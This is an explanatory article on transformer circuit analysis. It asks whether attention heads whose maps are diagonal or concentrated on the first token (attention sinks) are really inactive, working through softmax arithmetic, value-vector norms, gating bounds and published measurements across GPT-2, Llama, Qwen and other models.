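# Diagonal and First-Column Attention as Signs of Inactive Heads in Transformer Circuit Analysis

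## What does an attention map show, and what does it mean for a head to be inactive?

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. Their distinctive component is the attention head, which lets the computation at one position in a text draw on other positions. An attention map is the table of weights showing how much a head draws on each position. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. People studying how a model works usually look at the maps early on, and many of the maps look empty because the weight is either on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself, or in the first column, where nearly every token attends to the first one. People often take either pattern to mean that the head is inactive and can be set aside.

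Whether that reading is sound depends on what the head does with the weights, which the map does not show, and on what "inactive" means. Researchers use the word for at least three conditions.

### One attention head, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Many models place the same special token, called the beginning-of-sequence or BOS token, at the front of every text. The model then keeps one running vector per position, and each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the results back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself. The vector at each position may hold hundreds of numbers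 in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part (often called an MLP). The feedforward part processes each position separately. Attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). For example, the third word of a sentence can affect the prediction after the ninth only if some attention head carries information from the third position to a later one.

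An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, eight of them in the original transformer of 2017. Take one head, and write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, counting positions from 1. The head has four matrices of learned weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and works like this:

1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the position that is reading, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each position it could read from. These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers.
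2. It compares the query with each key. The score is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector.
3. It applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights $A_{ij}$. They are all positive, and for each reading position $i$ they sum to one.
4. It adds up the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the sum by $W_O$:

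$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The vector $h_i$ is the head output, which the layer adds to the residual stream at position $i$. The equation leaves out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, as Elhage and colleagues do. "Attend", "read" and "write" are the field's shorthand for these multiplications.

Suppose the text is the BOS token followed by "The cat sat", and the scores for the last position are 3, 0, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into 0.81, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.04. The head output at "sat" is the sum of 0.81 times the value vector of the BOS token, 0.04 times that of "The", 0.11 times that of "cat" and 0.04 times that of "sat", multiplied by $W_O$.

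Textbooks usually concatenate the results of all the heads and multiply them by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the layer's output equals the sum of the separate head outputs. We can therefore study a single head's contribution as a vector that can be measured or removed from the sum.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

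$W_Q$ and $W_K$ together produce the attention scores, which determine where the head attends. Researchers call this pair the query-key (QK) circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ act together as the product $W_O W_V$, the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. To illustrate the separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, saving every attention map, and then running it again with those maps fixed. The QK circuits no longer affect the output of the second run, and in the attention-only models of their paper, which lack feedforward layers, that output is a linear function of the input tokens.

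A head's attention map comes entirely from its QK side, so it doesn't show how much the head writes. Multiplying the head's $W_O$ by zero stops it from writing anything, and multiplying $W_O$ by a hundred makes its output a hundred times larger, but neither changes its map on the same text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of using attention weights alone as explanations, because they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

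### How to read the triangle

An attention map is usually drawn as a square heat map with one row for each query position and one column for each key position. Row $i$ shows where position $i$ reads from, and column $j$ shows which positions read from position $j$.

In a language model, half of the square is always blank. The model learns by predicting the next token, so position 3 must not be able to read position 4, which holds the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting every score with $j > i$ to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns those scores into weights of zero. The remaining weights form a triangle made up of the diagonal and everything below it.

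Here are three idealised maps for a text of four tokens, with dots for the masked cells.

```
  diagonal          first column      previous token

  1  .  .  .        1  .  .  .        1  .  .  .
  0  1  .  .        1  0  .  .        1  0  .  .
  0  0  1  .        1  0  0  .        0  1  0  .
  0  0  0  1        1  0  0  0        0  0  1  0
```

In the diagonal map every token attends to itself, and in the first-column map every token attends to the first token. The previous-token map has a line one cell below the diagonal. On a long text each cell is only about a pixel wide, so this line is easy to mistake for the diagonal, but it belongs to a very different kind of head, which carries information from each token to the next. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, found the previous-token head of a small model by looking for this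 line.

The top row is the same in all three maps because position 1 can only read from itself. The softmax of a single score $s$ is $e^s / e^s = 1$, so with ordinary softmax every head has $A_{11} = 1$ on every text. This cell is on both the diagonal and the first column, but it isn't evidence of either pattern because it is the same for every head. It affects averages most on short prompts. With four tokens, it guarantees every head an average diagonal weight and an average first-column weight of at least 0.25, while with a thousand tokens the guaranteed minimum is 0.001. The second row causes a smaller problem, because the first token is also the previous token there, so a first-column head and a previous-token head look alike until the third row.

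Real maps are less tidy. Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends either to the present token or to the one before it. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019), an early catalogue of such shapes, examined translation models, whose encoders have no causal mask, so each position can attend to the whole sentence and the maps fill the full square. It often found simple diagonals in the first encoder layer. It also found "partial" diagonals, in which most positions attend to themselves and a few attend elsewhere, and suggested that such a head may respond to something that only some positions have. Discarding a head with a partial diagonal is therefore risky, because its function may lie in the few rows that break the pattern.

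### Why anyone wants to discard heads

Circuit analysis means trying to explain a model's behavior by finding the parts that produce it and working out how they fit together. The term "circuit" has no agreed definition. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes circuits as connected subgraphs of attention and MLP operations. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda calls the term fuzzy and loosely defines a circuit as a part of the model that does some understandable computation.

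The best-known example involves two heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" appears again later. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "urs" holds information about "D". In a later layer, an induction head at the new "D" uses this information to attend to "urs", and raises the model's score for "urs" as the next token. The two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied has 16 heads. They identified one previous-token head and two induction heads by inspecting the attention maps, which left thirteen heads to explain or ignore.

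Sixteen attention maps fit on a page, but GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used for this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads and so produces 144 maps for every text. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, produces 9,216. The analysis in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* could still be done by hand, with 96 heat maps per sentence and ten sentences for each language pair. For larger models, researchers first sort heads by numerical scores. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that plots every head as a point, on axes the user picks from a list of per-head scores. One of these, the induction score, is the average attention weight on the pairs of positions where an induction head should attend. The average weight on the diagonal or in the first column is a similar score and takes about as little computation. If it could reliably rule out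 half the heads in a model, it would save researchers a lot of work.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. "This head does nothing here" is one such description, and it particularly needs checking because, as they note, attention patterns can often mislead. The standard check is ablation, which replaces a head's output or attention pattern with something uninformative, such as zeros, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

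### Three meanings of "inactive"

A head may be called inactive if the vector it adds to the residual stream is close to zero. In this sense, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) calls a head dormant on a given token if its contribution to the residual stream there is minimal. The usual argument about the first column also relies on this sense, because a head that attends to a token with a tiny value vector performs a no-op, leaving the residual stream almost unchanged. Checking this requires measuring the length of the head's output, which the attention map does not show.

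A head may instead be inactive in the sense that it *moves no information between positions*. A perfect diagonal guarantees this. When $A_{ii} = 1$, the head's output is $h_i = W_O W_V x_i$, a fixed linear transformation of what was already at that position. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that in the first layer, where the residual stream holds little besides the token itself, a head attending from $i$ to $i$ only re-expresses that token. In later layers, $x_i$ may already contain information that earlier heads brought in from other positions, but the diagonal head adds no more. An attention map comes closest to establishing this kind of inactivity, but it can't quite do so, because softmax gives every unmasked cell some weight, and even a small weight on a large value vector can move some information.

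"Inactive" can also mean that *the model can do without the head*, so ablating it doesn't change the answers. This depends on the rest of the model as much as on the head, so an attention map of one head can't establish it. The result holds only for the texts and questions tested.

A head that writes exactly zero also moves no information, and the model can certainly do without it. But a head that moves no information, or that the model can do without, does not necessarily write zero, as an invented example shows.

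Imagine a residual stream with two numbers per position and a head that attends only along the diagonal. Its OV circuit copies the first number with the sign reversed and ignores the second. Where the stream holds (3, 1), the head writes (−3, 0), and the stream becomes (0, 1). This head is inactive in the sense that it moves no information between positions. But it is active in the size of what it writes, because it adds a vector of length 3 to a stream of length about 3.2 and erases one of the two entries. It can also be active in its effect on the model's answers. If a later layer stores something new in the first entry and needs that entry to be empty, removing the head mixes the old 3 into the new content, and the answers may well change. Something like this head may exist in trained models. Elhage and colleagues report heads that attend mainly to the present token and whose OV matrices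 have large negative eigenvalues, as one would expect of a head that erases. They offer this as a hint about what such heads are for, but do not test it.

The opposite mismatch is just as easy to construct. Suppose a model has three identical induction heads, and a majority vote among them determines the next token. Each head writes a large vector and carries information across the text. Ablating any one of them leaves the answer unchanged because the other two still form a majority, but ablating two changes it. The heads' attention maps would show sharp lines well away from both the diagonal and the first column, so nobody would identify any of them as inactive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a similar vote among identical components to warn that a set of components can be enough to produce a behaviour without including every component that contributes to it.

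## Why is attention to the first token read as a head that is switched off?

Softmax makes the weights in each row of an attention map sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head copies information from an earlier mention of a name, and the text so far contains no name. The head must still put its full weight somewhere. If most of it falls on a token with a tiny value vector, the weighted sum of value vectors is tiny too, and the residual stream barely changes. On this account, the first token receives the weight when a head has nothing to retrieve, so a solid first column marks an inactive head.

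The account depends on the length of one vector, which the map doesn't show. Take the third position of a three-token text, with attention weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and let the value vectors of tokens 2 and 3 be (1, 0) and (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, assume that $W_O$ leaves vectors unchanged. Here is what the head writes for three choices of the first token's value vector:

| $v_1$ | Head output | Length of output |
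|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.07 |
| (0.1, 0) | (0.14, 0.05) | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.95 |

All three heads have the same attention map, but the first two write little and the third writes a vector almost as long as an ordinary value vector. In the middle row, the first token's value vector is only a tenth as long as the others. Because its attention weight is 0.90, it still supplies (0.09, 0) of the output, which is longer than the (0.05, 0.05) that the other two tokens supply together.

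### Where the reading came from

This interpretation appeared early in the study of attention maps. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presented a tool that shows a model's attention maps as a grid of thumbnails. Many of the thumbnails for GPT-2 looked alike, with all the attention on the first token. Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, which appears when the text lacks the linguistic property that a head captures, and suggested that models might benefit from a dedicated null position to receive such attention. The tool did not yet display value vectors, on which the argument depends, but Vig planned to add them.

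Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia and found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens, so the cell $A_{11}$, which always equals 1, accounts for less than four of those 57 percentage points. They called this "null attention" and left it out of their analysis as uninformative. Excluding it was reasonable in a study of how attention corresponds to grammar, but the 57% doesn't measure how much the heads write.

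The best early evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by predicting hidden words. BERT has no causal mask, so it reads text in both directions. Its attention collects on the separator token that follows each of the two passages in its input, rather than on the first token. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. The texts were mostly 128 tokens long with two separators each, so evenly spread attention would have given the two separators about 1/64 of the total.

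Clark and colleagues considered two explanations for attention to separators. One was that a head attends to a separator as a no-op, when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, in one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, picking out the right word 86.8% of the time, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. The other explanation was that separators gather information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If so, the separators should themselves attend broadly, but over 90% of their attention goes to separators.

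They then checked whether this attention mattered to BERT's predictions, using gradients. Write $L$ for the model's prediction error and $g_i$ for the gradient of $L$ with respect to the head output $h_i$. Since $h_i$ is a weighted sum, the effect on $L$ of slightly raising one attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot W_O v_j .$$

From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, these gradients become very small for separators. So attending slightly more or less to a separator hardly changes BERT's output, as one would expect of a no-op. This isn't quite proof of a no-op, because the product in the formula is small when the value vector is short, but also when the vector is long and points in a direction that doesn't affect the error. A gradient also describes only small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the attention were removed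 altogether. Clark and colleagues only "speculate" that the separators serve as a no-op.

The speculation has since become background knowledge. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) builds it into the definition of an attention sink, a token that draws heavy attention despite carrying little content and contributing little. Calling the first token a sink in this sense therefore presupposes much of what the no-op argument is meant to establish. The survey also reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. If a bright first column were enough to make a head inactive, hardly any heads in these models would be active. Not everyone accepts the no-op account. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists it alongside recent work arguing that the sink carries structured information about the whole input.

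### The first token as a gate

The argument becomes more precise if we split the first token off from the rest of the sum. For a position $i \ge 2$, let $\tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}/(1 - A_{i1})$ be the weights on the other tokens, scaled up so that they again sum to one. Then

$$h_i = A_{i1}\, W_O v_1 \;+\; (1 - A_{i1})\; W_O \sum_{j=2}^{i} \tilde A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

This is exact. The scaled-up weights are also what the softmax would give if the first token weren't there, because removing a token from a softmax leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. So the second sum is what the head would have written with the first token out of reach. If $v_1$ is close to zero, the first term drops out:

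$$h_i \approx (1 - A_{i1}) \times \text{(what the head would have written without the first token)}.$$

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive this form and call the factor $1 - A_{i1}$ an implicit gate. (MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a router sets how much each part of a network contributes.) A weight of 0.90 on the first token scales the head's output to a tenth, and a weight of 0.99 scales it to a hundredth. In the worked example, the renormalised weights on tokens 2 and 3 are 0.5 each, so without the first token the head would write (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. A tenth of that is the 0.07 in the table's first row.

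Fu and colleagues also show what opens the gate. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$,

$$1 - A_{i1} = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}} \;-\; s_{i1}\right),$$

so the first token's score works as a threshold that the other tokens have to beat together. Say the first token scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0. The gate is then 0.06 and the head is nearly shut. If one of the ten matches the query and scores 8, the gate jumps to 0.95. A head like this is shut only on texts without a match, which is how a head can be dormant on one text and active on another.

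They then score each head's importance by averaging $1 - A_{i1}$ over many tokens, which quantifies the first-column reading. Like the attention map, the score leaves out the value vectors, so it is reliable only to the extent that $v_1$ is negligible.

Fu and colleagues tested that assumption by setting the first token's value vector to zero in two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and running them on nine benchmarks. Doing this only in heads with an average first-token weight above 0.75 barely changed the scores. Qwen3-8B averaged 70.38, compared with 70.36 when unmodified. Doing it in every head lowered that average to 64.10. Most of the drop came from two benchmarks, including the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, where the score fell from 75.4 to 50.3 (guessing gives 25). Qwen3-14B lost only about one point on average. Fu and colleagues call the effect of zeroing every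 head negligible, which is fair for Qwen3-14B but hard to reconcile with Qwen3-8B's MMLU score.

The selective result is still good evidence that a head with a nearly solid first column is a no-op. The damage in the 8B model presumably came from heads below the 0.75 cutoff, which give the first token less weight but get something from it that the model uses. For these heads, a moderately bright first column would be a poor reason to assume that the first token contributes nothing.

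### What an exact no-op requires

How short does the first token's value vector have to be? Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, answer with a lemma. Suppose a head puts at least $1 - \epsilon$ of its weight on the first token at some set of positions, and its output at each of them has length at most $\delta$. Let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector, with all value vectors measured after multiplication by $W_O$. Then

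$$\lVert W_O v_1 \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

To prove the bound, we write the output as the first token's share plus a remainder from the other tokens. The remainder has total weight at most $\epsilon$, so its length is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. The first token's share is the output minus the remainder, so if both are short, the share is short too. Dividing the share by its weight, which is at least $1-\epsilon$, gives the bound. When $\epsilon = 0$, the remainder vanishes and the output is $W_O v_1$, so the head writes nothing only if $W_O v_1 = 0$.

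When the weight on the first token is below one, a nonzero first value vector can still cancel the contributions of the other tokens. In the worked example, a first value vector of about (−0.056, −0.056) gives an output of exactly zero, because 0.90 times that vector offsets the (0.05, 0.05) from the other two tokens. Its length is 0.08, within the lemma's bound of 0.11 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. But the same $v_1$ would not cancel the contributions of tokens 2 and 3 in a text that gave them different value vectors. As the weight on the first token approaches one, the largest $v_1$ that can be cancelled by the other tokens shrinks to zero.

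The same reasoning also gives a lower bound, which is more useful in practice. A head with weight at least $1-\epsilon$ on the first token must write a vector of length at least $(1-\epsilon)\lVert W_O v_1\rVert - \epsilon V_{\max}$. For the third row of the table, this bound is 0.8 and the actual length is 0.95. So a head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token must write a lot if that token's value vector is of ordinary size.

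Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head on a task that calls for a no-op. The head received sequences of 32 vectors and had to leave some unchanged and reduce the others to zero. The first position was a spare that didn't count towards the score. The trained head put 99.3% of its attention on the spare position when it had to leave a vector unchanged, and 1.2% otherwise. After $W_O$, the spare position's value vector had length 0.063, against 7.872 for ordinary ones. Setting the spare position's value vector to zero made no real difference to the error. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector, without changing the attention weights, raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500.

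Training can produce a head that has almost no effect when the task requires one, but the head's attention map would look the same if its output were very harmful. Measurements are needed to tell whether heads in language models come close to having no effect.

### How short the value vectors are in real models

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. From an early layer on, the first token's residual stream vector is much longer than those of other tokens, but its value vectors are much shorter than average. The length of the residual stream vector at the first position is therefore a poor guide to the size of what a head copies from it.

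In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with one to seven billion parameters. For each head, they divided the length of the first token's value vector by that of a typical value vector in the same head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model. They describe this as 3 to 10 times smaller than usual, although a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times smaller.

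Sink tokens at other positions can also have short value vectors. Diffusion language models start from a text of hidden tokens and fill it in over many steps. They have no causal mask, and their sinks move from step to step. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 normal tokens from each of two such models. The sinks' value vectors averaged 2.36 in length, against 7.60 for normal tokens, in LLaDA, and 3.15 against 7.79 in Dream.

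These vectors are all short, but the heads multiply them by a large weight. The table below gives the sink's contribution at a weight of 0.90, taking the length of an ordinary value vector as 1. All the other tokens together contribute at most about 0.10, and less if their value vectors point in different directions.

| Where measured | Sink value ÷ ordinary value | Sink's contribution at weight 0.90 |
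|---|---|---|
| Trained toy head (Fesser and colleagues) | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral models (Mudarisov and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| LLaDA (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Dream (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The sink's contribution is negligible only in the toy head. Across much of the range for trained language models, it is larger than the other tokens' combined contribution, so the approximation behind the gate form fails where people want to use it. A higher weight on the first token doesn't improve the approximation, because it shrinks the other tokens' contribution and leaves the sink's about the same.

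A count by Mudarisov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For each position, they multiplied every attention weight by the length of its value vector and recorded which token had the largest product. The first token had the largest product most often in about 51% of heads in Gemma-7B and 60% in Llama-3.2-1B, even after this correction for its short value vectors. In the other three models, the largest group was heads in which neither the first token nor the current one had the largest product most often.

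A head that attends mostly to the first token is better described as "turned down" than "switched off". If the first token gets 0.90 of the attention and its value vector is 0.30 times the ordinary length, the head's output is at most 0.37 times the ordinary length. Clearly active heads can have outputs this small. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over ten orthogonal value vectors of length 1 writes a vector of length 0.32. Mudarisov and colleagues also conclude that the sink isn't a pure no-op, partly because of its value vector's direction.

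### The first token's contribution as a constant

A second argument for discounting first-column attention holds even if the first token's value vector isn't short. In a model with a causal mask, position 1 can attend only to itself, so every head in the first layer outputs $W_O W_V x_1$ there, which depends only on the first token. The feedforward part handles each position separately, so the second layer's input at position 1 also depends only on the first token, as does the input to every later layer at that position. Gu and colleagues make this observation and compare the first token to a bias, a learned constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

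If the first token is always the same BOS token, a head's $v_1$ is the same vector for every prompt. The term $A_{i1} W_O v_1$ is then a fixed vector, $W_O v_1$, multiplied by an attention weight between 0 and 1. The weight can vary by position, and a later layer could in principle use this variation. But where the weight stays close to 1, the head adds nearly the same vector at each position, so it adds almost no information about the text.

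When a GPT-2 prompt begins with an ordinary word, as it often does, $v_1$ changes with that word but not with anything after it. Even this variation may be slight in newer models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that when the BOS token is removed, the vector at the first position still converges to the same direction across inputs within two layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that this can happen because a few entries in a sink token's vector are so large that normalisation nearly erases the rest, so the attention heads receive a nearly constant input.

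In the third row of the worked example, the head writes a large vector but moves very little information between positions. With $v_1 = (1, 0)$, its output has length 0.95, so the head is active in the sense that it writes something. But (0.90, 0) of that output comes from the BOS token and would be the same after any other text that produced the same weights. Only (0.05, 0.05) comes from the other tokens.

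The model may still need a head that looks switched off. For example, a head that puts a weight of exactly one on the BOS token at every position of every text always adds the same vector, $W_O v_1$. We could delete this head and add $W_O v_1$ to the layer's bias without changing the model's output. If we deleted the head and added nothing, every later layer would get an input shifted away from the inputs it was trained on.

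Fesser and colleagues found something close to this in vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. These models have no causal mask, so a sink's value vector need not be constant. In one such model, DINOv2-G, there were two groups of sinks. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and zeroing these vectors changed little. The others had value vectors of ordinary length and wrote much the same update to every patch. Zeroing these changed the model's final representations substantially, but replacing them with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from a different image, changed much less. The model therefore needed the large update from these sinks, which was mostly the same for every image. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) likewise describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias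 added to all tokens, and argues that even a short sink value vector need not be redundant.

The BOS token's constant value vector also helps explain a puzzling case from circuit analysis. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 9B sums with every answer one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. To find the heads that make it answer 7 to 3+3, they ran the model on these prompts and on prompts with correct sums, then copied the activity of one head at a time from the second run into the first. For ten heads, this directly shifted the balance between 6 and 7 by more than 2% of the difference between the two runs. Several of the ten, all in the last two layers, attend mainly to the current token and the BOS token, a pattern that combines the diagonal with the first column. Ye and colleagues note that people commonly interpret attention to the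 BOS token as a no-op.

A head can attend to the first token (BOS) and still affect the answer. The BOS token's value vector is identical in the two runs, so the effect of copying a head's activity from one run to the other has to come from the value vectors of other tokens or from a change in the attention weights. Ye and colleagues found that other heads in the circuit, which carry the "add one" rule from the examples, feed into the value vectors of these late heads and affect the answer through them.

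## Why does unused attention collect on the first token, and in which models does it not?

Softmax forces every head to put its attention somewhere, and the causal mask mostly explains why unused attention goes to the first token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token is the only one available to every position. A head that puts its unused attention on the same token at every position must therefore use the first.

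*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a GPT-2-style model without the causal mask for the first ten tokens. One token still dominated the attention map, but it was the fifth instead of the first. The paper also reports a model trained without positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text. The first token still received the most attention in 20% of combinations of head and reading position, compared with 33% in a matching model with the encodings. Positional encodings therefore strengthen the effect but aren't necessary for it.

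### How a model marks the first token

For many heads to attend to the same token, its key has to stand out in any text. In many current models, this begins with massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for a handful of activations that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in two fixed entries of the residual stream vector, at the starting token and at the first full stop or newline. Their values stay much the same from text to text.

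*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces how Llama and Qwen models produce them. Position 1 attends only to itself, so an attention layer can do no more there than multiply the normalised vector by a fixed matrix. In the early layers this turns the vector towards one particular direction, $u$, almost regardless of the token. A feedforward part then amplifies whatever lies along $u$. For each affected entry $k$, its output is roughly

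$$\lambda_k \,(u \cdot \tilde x)^2 ,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the normalised vector and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. A vector that points along $u$ gets an enormous value in those entries, and most other vectors get very little. In Llama 2 7B the feedforward part of the second layer does this. The layers after it add far too little to change the result, until one near the end adds roughly the opposite amount and cancels it.

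Almost any token triggers this process if it comes first. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* examines, 98.4% to 99.9% of the vocabulary does so at the first position, but rarely at later ones. Most of the exceptions are characters that rarely appeared in the training data.

Normalisation then makes these tokens' vectors nearly identical. Suppose two unrelated tokens have the vectors (1000, 3, −2, 1) and (1500, −1, 4, 2). Dividing each by its length and multiplying by the square root of the number of entries gives (2.000, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002) and (2.000, −0.001, 0.005, 0.003), so a head computes nearly the same key from both. In heads with a sink, the queries of other tokens lie closer to that key than to ordinary keys, so attention goes to the first token by default. In other heads, the queries lie closer to ordinary keys, and the attention map has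 no bright first column.

### The circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out the details for GPT-2 small. This model adds a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. When we multiply out the query and the key, one term of the attention score is

$$b_Q \cdot W_K x_j .$$

The term depends on the key position $j$ but not on the query position, so it raises or lowers attention to $j$ from every position. It is far larger for $j = 1$ than for any other position.

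In GPT-2, unused attention collects on the first token because of how the query bias, the key weights and the positional encoding interact. The model adds a learned vector $p_j$ to the token at position $j$, and the first layer's feedforward part turns $p_1$ into a vector with three entries that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The key weights and the query bias together respond most strongly to those same entries.

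Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each ingredient by changing one thing at a time and running the model on 300 texts of 40 tokens (ordinary English, maths problems and code). They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each text to position 1, excluding the first three layers and the last. Evenly spread attention would give about 0.03.

| Change to the model | Weight on position 1 |
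|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw encodings at the same point instead | 0.557 |
| Remove all positional encodings | 0.099 |
| Skip every feedforward part | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three huge entries | 0.367 |
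| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 |

The identity of the first token has almost no effect on the sink, but replacing its positional encoding removes the sink entirely. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the processed encoding, not the raw one. The other ingredients explain less, since 45% of the original weight remains without the query bias and 65% remains without the three key entries. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore acknowledge that something else contributes. Skipping every feedforward part is also an imprecise test because it disrupts everything else the model computes.

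They infer that other architectures must build their sinks differently. Many models have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feedforward layers and in transformers without positional encodings. So each ingredient GPT-2 relies on is missing from some model that still has a sink. This is a sound argument that no single set of weights is responsible in every model, but different models can still share a general mechanism. In both GPT-2 and Llama, a few huge entries at position 1 produce a key that scores highly with most queries.

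Sinks can form even without the huge activation entries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports on Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch with one design choice changed at a time. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 153, yet the share of heads with a sink rose from 46% to 61%. Training seems to produce sinks by whatever mechanism the architecture allows, which suggests that they are useful.

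### What a model gains from a sink

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), Xiao's group attributed sinks to surplus attention, the weight that a query must still assign when it has no strong match. Vig had explained the null pattern in much the same way.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, start from the whole network instead of the single head. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and many rounds of averaging make the vectors more and more alike until the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. They call this over-mixing, and argue that sinks protect against it. Their main result bounds how far a small change to token $i$ can affect position $j$ after $L$ layers:

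$$\text{effect of } i \text{ on } j \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar A^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar A^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar A^{(1)}_{k_1,i} .$$

Each path is a route information could take from $i$ to $j$, moving to another position or staying put at each layer. $\bar A$ is the sum of the attention weights of all the heads in a layer, plus a term for staying put, and the constant $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. If every head puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token, a step between two other tokens carries a fifth of the weight it would otherwise have, and a path with two such steps carries a twenty-fifth. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing the text would also change them.

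If this account is right, sinks should be stronger in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. The models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sink, and sinks became much more common as the sequences got longer, while all the models predicted text about equally well. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8B model give the BOS token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

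Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model falls on the BOS token in a typical prompt. They cite the 78% figure for this, but that figure is a share of heads, not of attention. The two figures are compatible, because if 78% of heads each put at least 0.8 of their attention on BOS, those heads already account for 63% of all attention.

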